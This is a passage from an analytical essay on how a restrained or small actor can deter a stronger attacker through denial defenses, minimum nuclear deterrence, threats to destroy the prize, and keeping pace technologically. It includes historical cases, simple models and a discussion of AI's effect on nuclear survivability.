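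After France fell in 1940, Germany, Italy and territory under their control surrounded Switzerland. Swiss commanders moved much of the army into the Alps, accepting that an invader might take the lowlands, where most Swiss people lived. Germany drew up invasion plans but never used them. The prospect of mountain warfare may have helped deter an invasion, but Germany also had larger campaigns to fight and benefited from Swiss trade, banking and railways.

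In a clearer case, denial worked after deterrence had failed. According to Zilincik and Sweijs, India placed troops in difficult Himalayan terrain to deny China any gains along the border. China attacked anyway in September 1967, made no inroads, and withdrew.

Many proposals for defending Taiwan favor large numbers of mobile missiles, sea mines and drones that could sink an invasion fleet. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) wants the United States and its allies to go further and use every tool of state power to deny China any plausible definition of victory. *A Hybrid Deterrence Model for Countering China* argues that denial alone is not enough. There is some support for that view, because if Beijing values Taiwan highly enough, even a small chance of success could justify an attack.

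Ukraine's army failed to deter Russia in February 2022, in part because Russian leaders expected a quick victory. It then stopped the advance on Kyiv, and Russia withdrew from the north by early April. Ukraine has survived as a state and kept most of its land, but Russia has kept large areas in the south and east. Ukraine has depended heavily on foreign weapons, money and intelligence, so the war does not show what a country of its size could do alone.

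Cheap drones have since greatly increased the losses an army takes when it advances. Both armies use them to watch the front almost continuously and to hit vehicles that cost many times more. An attacker that gathers tanks for a breakthrough risks losing them before they arrive, so Russian infantry has often moved forward in very small groups, gaining ground slowly and with heavy losses. Drones therefore raise C for the attacker as well as lowering p.

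The same drones also strike the defender's supply trucks, however, and they protect whichever side currently holds the ground. Ukraine has to attack to recover the territory it lost, and drones make that harder too. This kind of advantage helps a restrained actor most before it has lost any territory.

### Why deterred attacks are hard to count

Nakao cites two studies, by Pape (1996) and by Toft and Zhukov (2012), that found denial more effective than punishment. Both examined force used in conflicts already under way, so they provide little evidence about attacks that never started.

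The absence of an attack does not show that deterrence worked, because it is possible that nobody wanted to attack. A book review published by Air University Press criticizes case studies of Israeli and Japanese missile defense because neither connects the defenses to an enemy's decision to abandon an attack. Western security cooperation may also have helped limit Russia's aims in eastern Ukraine after the Minsk II ceasefire agreement of 2015, but RAND regards the extent of its contribution as uncertain.

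Statistical studies have not settled whether it is better to block an attack or punish it. Signorino and Tarar (2006) studied attempts to deter attacks on allies and found that the balance of forces and nuclear weapons both influenced decisions, as did alliances, trade and types of government. Many of their findings contradicted earlier research.

Archives sometimes help explain why an attack never happened, as the German plans for Switzerland do, but there is rarely a single reason why a plan went unused. Attacks that went ahead are easier to study, but they come disproportionately from attackers who thought the defense was weak or the prize was worth the losses. A list of invasions therefore tends to understate how often strong defenses prevent attacks.

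## What nuclear weapons have secured for small states

A single nuclear warhead can destroy much of a city, so even a weak state with a few of them can threaten enormous harm. Around 1960 the French air force general Pierre Gallois argued that France therefore did not need to match the Soviet arsenal, only to be able to do more harm than conquering France was worth to Moscow. If Moscow valued several of its own cities above the whole of France, a force that could destroy several cities would be enough. Strategists call this policy minimum deterrence.

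The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz applied similar reasoning to nuclear powers in general. According to an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, he claimed that "more may be better" because the prospect of mutual destruction would stabilize every international rivalry. Leaders planning a conventional war can convince themselves that victory will be easy, as they did in 1914. Waltz thought they could hardly make that mistake about nuclear war, since anyone can predict what a few warheads would do to a capital city.

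Suppose an attacker values a conquest at 100 and one of its own cities at 2,000. Even if the invasion were certain to succeed and brought no other losses, it would not be worthwhile once the attacker saw more than a 5% chance of losing the city. This helps explain why, as *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* reports, optimists often think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

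### How many warheads are enough

An attacker will want to destroy the small state's warheads before launch, so the state has to count the ones that would survive and reach their targets. Suppose it has 50 warheads. Each has a 10% chance of surviving a surprise attack, and each survivor has a 50% chance of reaching its target. Each warhead then has a 5% chance of arriving, so 2.5 arrive on average. If the warheads fail independently, the chance that none arrives is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. The attacker therefore faces about a 92% chance of at least one nuclear explosion at home.

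That figure collapses if the warheads share a weakness. If all 50 are in one hidden base, and the base has a 10% chance of escaping destruction, the average is still 2.5, because one time in ten all 50 survive and about 25 get through. But nine times in ten, nothing arrives. A single command link has a similar effect if the crews cannot launch without an order:

| Arrangement | Average number arriving | Chance that at least one arrives |
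|---|---|---|
| 50 warheads that fail independently | 2.5 | 92% |
| The same, but better sensors cut each one's chance of survival to 2% | 0.5 | 39% |
| All 50 in one hidden base | 2.5 | 10% |
| 50 independent warheads, with a 40% chance that the attacker cuts their only command link | 1.5 | 55% |
| 200 independent warheads with the same link | 6 | 60% |
| 50 independent warheads with two such links, which fail independently | 2.1 | 78% |

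With one link, no number of warheads can raise the chance above 60%. A second link does more good than 150 extra warheads.

Nuclear powers have prepared for losing contact between their leaders and their forces. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and national security, described two such arrangements in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, by most accounts, Perimeter would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

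The attacker also has to believe that the small state would launch, even if a nuclear-armed attacker would destroy it in return. A government about to lose its whole country might launch, but one about to lose a few border villages almost certainly would not.

### Attacks that went ahead, and conquests that did not

Several states have attacked outlying or disputed land held by nuclear powers. In October 1973, when many governments already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Egypt planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip on the far bank. Fear of Israel's nuclear weapons may have limited Egypt's aims, but so did the short range of the anti-aircraft missiles that covered its troops.

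In April 1982 Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory with about 1,800 inhabitants. Hardly anyone could have believed that Britain would use nuclear weapons on Buenos Aires over the islands, and Britain recaptured them with a conventional force. In August 2024 Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region and occupied several hundred square miles. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, but it pushed the Ukrainians back over the following months with conventional forces, including North Korean soldiers.

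Argentina could not have conquered Britain, and Ukraine could not have conquered Russia, so these two cases show what nuclear weapons fail to deter but not whether they deter conquest. India and Pakistan are better evidence about conquest, because India's economy is about ten times the size of Pakistan's. In 1971, before either had nuclear weapons, the Indian army invaded East Pakistan in support of a rebellion, and the territory became Bangladesh. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied heights near Kargil. India fought for weeks to recover them but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles into Pakistan, and the two exchanged air, missile and drone strikes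 for four days before a ceasefire.

Fighting has continued, but India has not launched another invasion like that of 1971. The comparison is imperfect because East Pakistan was a thousand miles from the rest of Pakistan and much of its population welcomed the Indian army.

North Korea is the most lopsided case. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it, yet have little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. In the farming example, the larger state outspent the smaller by only nine and a half to one. But nuclear weapons are not the only reason for North Korea's security. Between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006, it relied on artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China, and nobody invaded it.

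Two states that gave up nuclear weapons or the pursuit of them later came under attack. Libya abandoned its nuclear program in December 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. Libya had never come close to a working weapon, so it gave up only the prospect of a deterrent. Ukraine inherited roughly 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. When it agreed to hand them over, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 to respect its borders and not to attack it, but none of them promised to fight for it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

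Ukraine did not inherit a usable nuclear deterrent, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. Building a usable force would have taken time and money, and Russia might have attacked before the force was ready. Still, if Ukraine had built one, marching on Kyiv would have been far more dangerous for Russia.

Nuclear-armed states have suffered raids, air strikes and the loss of outlying land, but nobody has conquered one. This record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it seems, because only nine states have nuclear weapons, several of them would be too powerful to conquer anyway, and the outright conquest of any state has been rare since 1945.

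### What the statistics add

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Earlier work had suggested that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods they considered more appropriate, Bell and Miller found no significant difference. The earlier estimate is therefore no longer good evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war between states that have them, though there are too few nuclear pairs and too few wars to conclude that the weapons have no effect.

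Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but not more war, between pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons. They suspect that states expand their interests once they have the bomb. If so, a state may find restraint harder after it has made itself secure. But a later reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, finds that Bell and Miller's result depends heavily on which pairs of states are compared and how the analysis combines them.

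Nuclear rivals may also fight by other means. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict to the usual data and found significantly more of it between nuclear states. Theory points in a similar direction. In a model that Trager helped to develop, described in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024), conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Conversely, when both arsenals are secure, a border war is less likely to turn nuclear and is therefore safer to start, so a small state with a secure arsenal still needs to guard its border.

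Nuclear weapons seem much better for keeping things than for taking them. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) collected more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change the status quo, for example by giving up territory. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are little use for seizing things and because punishing someone with them would badly damage the user's own interests.

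Their finding is disputed. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Matthew Kroenig defended his own finding that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents' tend to prevail in crises, and pointed out that the two studies measure different things. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides neglect selection. States that expect to lose a confrontation can back out early, so the crises that continue are mostly between well-matched opponents, and the success rate in those crises is a poor measure of the weapons' influence.

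If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, an expansionist actor cannot easily use nuclear threats to extort land from a non-nuclear neighbor. It can still seize the land first and then use its arsenal to discourage anyone from taking it back. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their book, gives Russia's actions in Ukraine as an example of this danger.

### Protecting the weapons from a first strike

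States protect their warheads mainly by hardening, in concrete silos, and by concealment, on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that accurate weapons have undermined hardening and that better sensors have undermined concealment. A warhead that lands half as far from a silo needs only about an eighth of the explosive power to produce the same blast pressure there.

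Smaller explosions also cause less fallout. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) estimates that very precise, low-yield weapons could reduce deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken one of the reasons leaders have had not to attempt one.

Among other objections, Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019) argue in *New Era or New Error?*, a published reply to Lieber and Press, that the pair gave no technically valid grounds for doubting that American missile submarines would survive. This offers less reassurance to smaller nuclear powers. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker that could find it and destroy the others in port could eliminate the whole force.

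### Whether AI could find the weapons

The debate since 2025 has largely been about whether AI could find hidden nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and of AI systems that locate every mobile launcher. Horowitz describes a scenario in which sensors monitor narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, drones watch launchers on land, and algorithms combine the data fast enough to track weapons almost as they move. Pimpale adds that satellite radar can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine in some conditions, and that satellite lasers might find even a stationary one within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

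Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a country could track enemy submarines well enough to attempt a disarming strike. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers depend mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Searchers would have to cover tens of millions of square miles. Underwater drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate covertly over long distances, and an enemy can sabotage sensors or play recordings of submarines to mislead the searchers. They would also have to find every submarine at once, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The United States became quite good at tracking noisy Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, but never good enough to attempt such a strike.

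Mobile launchers may be easier to find, because states already have many images that could be used to train an algorithm to recognize them. But the attacker needs to know where each launcher will be when the missile lands. A launcher that can drive at 50 kilometers an hour across open country could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square kilometers six minutes after the last sighting, and about 2,000 square kilometers after half an hour. Frequent sightings therefore help the attacker a great deal. The defender can respond by driving faster, since doubling the speed makes the area four times as large, or by using netting, tunnels and decoys, which a fairly poor country can afford.

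Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, gives more general reasons to doubt that AI can see through all this. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains two of them. First, battlefield data may be false, and deciding which data to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. Second, many different situations may be consistent with the same readings, and the computing needed to identify the true one can grow faster than anyone can add computers. Lin points out that this second result applies to the worst case. An attacker may face only ordinary cases, or may accept an approximate answer.

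The argument from deception is stronger. The defender knows its own forces and can test its deceptions against a simulated attack, while the attacker can never rehearse against the real target. AI can also help the defender produce false signals. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review of the book, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which combine deepfakes, fake signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy.

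Pimpale replies that a defender far behind in AI could not afford to keep up. By the mid-2030s, Pimpale argues, AI could cut the leading country's costs of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten, making huge satellite networks and interceptors for any surviving missiles affordable. The evidence comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their budgets on research and 21–22% on administration. Eliminating both would reduce total costs by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper production and components. Pimpale expects savings there too, since a device that helps satellites orient themselves can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. A tenfold reduction is possible, but the accounts alone do not establish it.

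Whether a nuclear deterrent holds depends largely on whether AI improves faster than the defender can adapt. The defender would notice many new satellites or ocean sensors and have years to respond, but might not notice better software for analyzing data the attacker already collects. Winter-Levy considers this one way the defender could become vulnerable for a time, although governments are usually slow to put new technology to military use, and an attacker would be risking its own cities on an untested system.

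A small nuclear state has less room for error than the great powers that feature in most of this debate. It has fewer hiding places, fewer submarines, less money for replacements and fewer warheads to retaliate with. Strategists disagree about whether destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal is useful. Russia could still have hundreds of warheads left, but a state with 50 would have only five, which an attacker might hope to intercept. A restrained actor that relies on a small arsenal therefore has to keep track of what its rivals can see, and keep getting better at hiding for as long as they get better at searching.

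### Accidents

Some of the measures that protect a small arsenal also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving launchers faster, communicating with them less and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. A government that fears losing its command link may also automate retaliation, which *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses as a way to deter a first strike. A fully automatic system would have no officer to catch a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and he correctly judged it to be a malfunction.

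Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident their weapons would survive an attack. This suggests that small nuclear states, which have the least secure arsenals, will feel the most pressure to take such risks. AI could also help them, for instance by detecting launches sooner, which would give leaders more time to think, but there is no large dataset of real nuclear attacks for training a warning system.

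Any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually adds up to a large one, which matters to an actor that wants to survive for a long time. Nobody knows the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war, but if it were one in 500, the chance over a century would be 18%.

### Relying on someone else's weapons

Most small states have no nuclear weapons, and some rely on an ally's. Gallois thought no government would risk its own cities for another country, which was one of his reasons for wanting a French bomb. This may be too pessimistic, since the fear that the protector might respond can be enough to deter an attacker. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, American allies may no longer be able to rely on American guarantees, and might even have reason to fear American coercion.

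A protector can make its promise more believable by acquiring the means to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons, because it would then suffer less in a war fought for its ally. Those means also threaten other states' arsenals, including small ones. Those states may respond by building more weapons or putting them on higher alert, so protecting one small state can make another less safe.

### The years before the weapon is ready

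A state that decides to build a nuclear weapon becomes a target before it has a deterrent. The United States seriously considered crippling China's program in the early 1960s, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) concludes from conflicts between 1945 and 2001 that the path to nuclear weapons is often violent.

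Secrecy might protect a state during this period, and AI could make secrecy easier or harder. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a race between technologies for building weapons covertly and technologies for detecting such efforts. If the first kind improves faster, covert programs become more likely to succeed. But a hidden weapon deters nobody until its owner reveals it, and a rival may attack on suspicion alone.

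North Korea had its artillery and an alliance with China to protect it while it built the bomb. Few small states have similar protection, and nearly all have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons. A small state that tried to build them would probably face sanctions, and perhaps an attack, years before it had a usable arsenal.

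## Threatening to destroy what the attacker wants

A weak state that can neither stop an invader nor threaten it with terrible harm may still ruin what the invader came for. The attacker would then win the war but lose more than it gained. Retreating armies have long burned crops and stores for a similar reason, a practice known as scorched earth. To deter an invasion, the weak state has to make the threat before the war starts.

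Suppose the holder destroys a fraction d of the prize before losing control of it. If there is no threat of retaliation, the attacker goes ahead when

p(1 − d)V − C > 0

With a prize worth 100, an even chance of success and fighting costs of 20, as in the earlier example, the attack is worth 50(1 − d) − 20. It stops paying once d exceeds 0.6. Changes in the situation can move this threshold a long way:

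| Situation | Share of the prize the holder has to destroy |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% |
| The attacker is certain to win | 80% |
| Fighting costs the attacker only 2 | 96% |
| Stronger defenses halve the attacker's chance of winning | 20% |
| War also costs the attacker trade worth 15 | 30% |

If the attacker would lose almost nothing by fighting, the holder has to threaten to destroy almost all of the prize to deter an attack, because destroying it can reduce the attacker's gains to zero but no further. A very weak state therefore gets little from this threat alone. The threat works much better when the state also has an army that could inflict heavy losses on the invader or make the invasion's success uncertain.

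The table also assumes the attacker is sure the holder will carry out the destruction. If the holder could destroy everything, but the attacker thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will, the attack in the starting case is worth 25 − 20 = +5.

### What the holder has to arrange

The destruction has to be quick, reliable and hard for the attacker to prevent, and the attacker has to know about it beforehand. These requirements conflict. Publicizing the preparations helps an attacker plan a raid to stop them, and explosives that are always ready to fire can go off by accident.

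In October 1944 an American bomb set off the demolition charges that German engineers had fitted to a Rhine bridge in Cologne, destroying it while Germany still needed it. Hitler then ordered engineers not to fit charges until the enemy was close. When American troops reached the bridge at Remagen the following March, the hurried demolition failed and they crossed the river.

Switzerland made better use of demolition in the same war. Its Alpine railways, which ran through the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels, carried goods between Germany and Italy, including much of the coal that Italy could no longer import by sea. The Swiss army prepared to blow up tunnels and bridges if Germany invaded. Germany could already use the railways while it was at peace with Switzerland, and would have lost that use by invading. The threat was easier to believe because the tunnels mattered more to the German and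 Italian war effort than to Switzerland's survival. The threat was at most one of several reasons why Germany never invaded.

Sweden similarly threatened to destroy its iron mines, a key source of material for German industry (McKinney and Harris, *Broken Nest*, 2021).

### How much a conqueror can extract

A holder might hope to do without explosives, on the theory that strikes, sabotage and guerrilla war would make any modern country worthless to an occupier. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) tested this against five occupations of industrial societies:

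- Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany in the First World War
- the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24
- the Japanese empire
- Western Europe under the Nazis
- Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union

Liberman asked whether occupations were profitable, leaving out the cost of winning the war. He concluded that they could be if the occupier was ruthless enough to suppress resistance. He blamed a lack of ruthlessness for the losses in Belgium and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation. He estimated, conservatively in his view, that a conquered country was worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

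*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White 2006) reports that French payments to Germany rose from 19.5% of GDP in 1940 to 36.8% in 1941 and 55.5% in 1943. Over the whole occupation, they came to 111% of France's 1939 GDP. Germany charged far more than its occupying army cost and left the Vichy government to raise the money, which kept the cost of collection low. Germany also took labor. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) estimates that prisoners of war and conscripted civilians working for Germany made up about a tenth of the French labor force.

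These gains did not make the war profitable. *Understretch*, a chapter on economic power and war, estimates that Germany's revenue from all occupied territory peaked at 16% of its gross national product in 1943, far less than the war was costing. It also argues that Germany extracted so harshly that it shrank the economies it was exploiting.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that Liberman's cases are typical. The sample includes only countries that a conqueror controlled well enough to exploit, and these may have been less willing to resist in the first place. Britain in 1940 would probably have been much harder to exploit than France, but Germany never conquered it. Brooks also disputes the Soviet case, citing a report that put Soviet subsidies to Eastern European allies at $17 billion a year, a figure that shocked the Soviet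 premier in 1988.

Brooks argues that conquest now yields less in the most advanced economies, because companies spread production across many countries and depend more on knowledge. A conqueror can seize a factory there and still lack the foreign suppliers and skilled workers that made it valuable. This helps a restrained actor whose wealth depends on people who could leave. An actor that lives off mines or farmland has much less of this protection, and it can't rely on popular hostility to make those resources worthless to a ruthless occupier.

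### Taiwan's chip plants

McKinney and Harris apply the idea to Taiwan. They think China could probably conquer the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst told them that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to take 24 hours to respond.

Under one proposal, Taiwan would threaten to destroy the plants of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's most important chipmaker, if China invades. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, so losing TSMC would hurt Chinese industry for years. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and prepare an embargo on chip exports to China. Taiwan could also aim missiles at chip plants on the mainland.

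The plan threatens to wreck TSMC, which would lower the value of the conquest, and to cut off chips that China already buys, which would be a punishment. McKinney and Harris call the whole plan deterrence by punishment. They also quote Mao Zedong telling Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want Taiwan back yet because it was "not wantable".

They concede that no single penalty in the package would be enough, and that the strategy means accepting that China can likely take Taiwan if it chooses. They also want the United States to restate that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence, which would make peace more tolerable for Beijing. If Chinese leaders believe that waiting means losing Taiwan for good, they may invade even when the invasion itself would do China more harm than good.

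The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan's military needs advanced chips to make missiles, so destroying TSMC would weaken the defense during the war. It favors an embargo on chips for China instead. Taiwan could reduce the problem by stockpiling chips and destroying a plant only when it is about to be captured. An embargo on finished chips would not stop a conqueror from running captured plants, but an embargo on equipment might. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* quotes a warning that TSMC could not continue production without equipment from companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

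There may already be a way to disable the plants without explosives. In May 2024, *Chip wars* (The Next Web, 2024) and articles in other outlets reported that ASML could shut down its machines in Taiwan remotely, based on unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* (South China Morning Post) reported that ASML had reassured officials about this ability when the Dutch government raised the threat of an invasion, and that TSMC and ASML declined to comment.

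A remote switch could work faster than a demolition team. If the shutdown is reversible, a false alarm would also do less harm, but a skilled invader might be able to reverse it. Taiwan would be relying partly on a foreign company to act, and an invader might cut the connection before the switch is used.

### Whether the holder would carry out the threat

Once an invasion has succeeded, blowing up the country's main industry will not undo it. The population still has to earn a living, and the government loses one of the few things it could bargain with. A threat to retaliate has a similar weakness, but a government that destroys its own industry harms its own people. An invader can exploit this by offering mild treatment to anyone who hands over the plants intact. The Vichy government chose cooperation in 1940 partly because it expected a violent seizure if it refused.

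The holder still has some reason to carry out the threat if the war will continue elsewhere. A government going into exile may want to stop the invader from using the captured industry against its allies.

McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that would automatically destroy the industry once someone has confirmed an invasion. If senior officials have to confirm it, the invader can try to capture or persuade them. If sensors trigger the mechanism without human approval, a malfunction could destroy the industry in peacetime. As with automated nuclear retaliation, even a small yearly risk of this accumulates. A saboteur with access to the system could do the same damage.

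Making the mechanism automatic doesn't solve the problem of small encroachments either. Few people would believe Taiwan would destroy TSMC because China had seized a lightly inhabited island, and a mechanism set to respond to such a minor attack would be extremely dangerous to own.

### Attackers who want something else

The holder can destroy only part of what some attackers want. Suppose 60 of the prize's 100 units are the political value of ruling the territory. Even if the holder destroys the other 40, the attack is still worth 30 − 20 = +10.

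McKinney and Harris consider a version of this objection, since nationalism is a large part of China's claim to Taiwan. They reply that Chinese leaders also care about economic growth and stability at home, and have found the status quo tolerable in the past. Their answer is reasonable, but it relies on the economic crisis an invasion would cause in China, because losing the plants as booty would not be enough to deter one.

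An attacker that wants to weaken a rival may welcome the destruction. Tom's Hardware suggests that China might consider it worthwhile to deprive the United States of advanced chips, even if China could never run Taiwan's plants itself. If so, Taiwan would advance one of China's aims by carrying out a threat to destroy them.

Iraq's burning of Kuwait's oil wells is an extreme example of destruction that failed to stop an attacker. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and declared it an Iraqi province. Its troops later fitted explosives to the wells, and in early 1991 they set more than 600 on fire as an American-led coalition drove them out. The coalition wanted to expel Iraq, and burning the wells did not make that goal less valuable. The fires also consumed less than 2% of Kuwait's oil reserves, because nearly all the oil was still underground. Firefighters put out the last fire in November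 1991, and production recovered within a few years.

### The holder's values and the resemblance to extortion

Some restrained actors cannot sincerely threaten to destroy what the attacker wants, because it is also what they are trying to protect. A community that gave up expansion to look after an ancient forest can hardly threaten to burn it. Such a holder should look for something else to threaten that the attacker values more than the holder does, such as a railway tunnel. It also has to consider outsiders' interests. Companies around the world use TSMC's chips, so even governments friendly to Taiwan have reasons to oppose blowing up the plants that make them.

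Threatening to destroy something valuable unless others comply resembles extortion, although a holder defending itself asks only to be left alone, not for something new. But it could use the same explosives for extortion, and a holder that can disrupt the world's chip supply might be tempted to demand aid or better terms of trade.

The distinction also depends on who the rightful owner is. Iraq claimed to own the Kuwaiti wells, and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. An attacker that sees the threat as extortion may refuse to give in, even at a loss, to discourage others from making similar threats.

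### Burning a star system before an invader arrives

A civilization that holds a star system could in principle make the same threat. If it saw an invader coming, it could use up its stored energy and scatter its usable matter, leaving too little to make the journey worthwhile.

The holder might have a lot of warning. An invader that crosses ten light-years at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years, but the light from its departure arrives after ten, leaving the holder 90 years to prepare. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 37 days.

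Destroying most of a star system would take much longer than that. Suppose the holder could use the entire energy output of a star like the Sun without waste. Pulling apart a planet like Earth against its own gravity would take about a week. A planet like Jupiter would take well over a century, and the star itself, which contains nearly all the system's mass, would take tens of millions of years. The invader could also collect some of the scattered matter. The holder could probably destroy its own machines and energy stores in time, but most of the raw material would remain.

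The holder could also need to destroy an extremely high fraction of the prize. A small craft that grows by using local materials, like the seeds in Hanson's model of colonization, may take almost no resources to send compared with what a star system contains. If an attack uses resources worth a millionth of the prize and has an even chance of success, the holder has to leave less than two millionths of the prize's value to deter it. An invader that wants only enough material to launch more craft might be satisfied with a few surviving asteroids. The threat is more promising where other defenses force the invader to send a large fleet that takes many resources to build.

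The threat works only against attackers with certain values. An actor that wants energy to support its own population, or matter to build things, has a reason to go elsewhere. An actor with locust-like values may also go elsewhere if it cares about its own growth. But if it wants resources consumed, no matter by whom, burning the system's resources gives it what it wants.

The threat also fails against an attacker that is content to deny resources to others, perhaps because it fears what the holder might become. Such an attacker succeeds whether it captures the system or the holder destroys it. The threat of vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would spread through space and destroy everything it reached, might still deter such an attacker, but only because it would also endanger the attacker's own territory. Otherwise, the holder has to block the attack or threaten something else the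 attacker is afraid to lose.

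## Keeping up technologically without expanding

Border defenses that can stop a rival today may not stop it after fifty years of growth. How long a restrained actor can hold what it has depends on how fast the rival grows and whether the restrained actor can still get new technology.

### How long a fixed advantage lasts

Suppose a restrained actor and its rival start with the same military spending, D. The restrained actor keeps spending D every year, while the rival's spending grows at a rate g and reaches De^(gt) after t years. The rival has enough to break through once it spends k times as much as the defender, which happens when e^(gt) = k. Solving for t gives the holding time:

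t = ln(k) / g

With a k of 10, the restrained actor holds for 77 years if its rival grows at 3% a year, and for under 8 years at 30%. Holding time depends on the logarithm of k, so improving defenses enough to double k to 20 adds only 23 years at 3% growth and 2.3 years at 30%. Halving the rival's growth rate has a larger effect, because it doubles the holding time.

The formula assumes that k never changes, that the rival can use all its growth for attack, and that the two sides start equal. It also treats the holder as secure until the attacker has an even chance of winning. Changing these assumptions one at a time, with k starting at 10, gives:

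| Case | Rival grows 3% a year | Rival grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 77 years | 7.7 years |
| New technology cuts k by 2% a year | 46 years | 7.2 years |
| The rival can use only half of its added output for attack | 98 years | 9.8 years |
| The rival starts with three times the holder's spending | 40 years | 4.0 years |
| The holder wants the attacker's chance kept below 10% (with m at 3) | 52 years | 5.2 years |
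| The holder's own spending grows 2% a year | 230 years | 8.2 years |

At 3% growth, how long a holder lasts depends heavily on the details, and one that grows a little itself can last for centuries. At 30%, the holder lasts between four and ten years in every case.

The holder can last forever if there is a limit to the rival's growth. If the rival's spending levels off at eight times the holder's, a k of 10 keeps the attacker's chances below 50 percent permanently. A short, fully covered border can have a similar effect, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model.

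### Why size helps with technology

A large economy can pay more researchers than a small one, and it needs more of them every decade to keep growing at the same rate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, American research effort rose 23-fold while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Doubling the density of computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports the general result that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

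An isolated actor with a fixed number of researchers would therefore fall behind a rival that kept hiring. It could delay this by moving more of its people into research. American research effort grew by 4.3% a year over the period Bloom and colleagues studied. An economy of fixed size that started out spending 3% of its income on research could match that growth for about 54 years, but by then research would take up 30% of its income.

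But few actors have to discover everything themselves. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. Copying is easier than inventing because the imitator already knows that the technology works and can often buy an example and take it apart.

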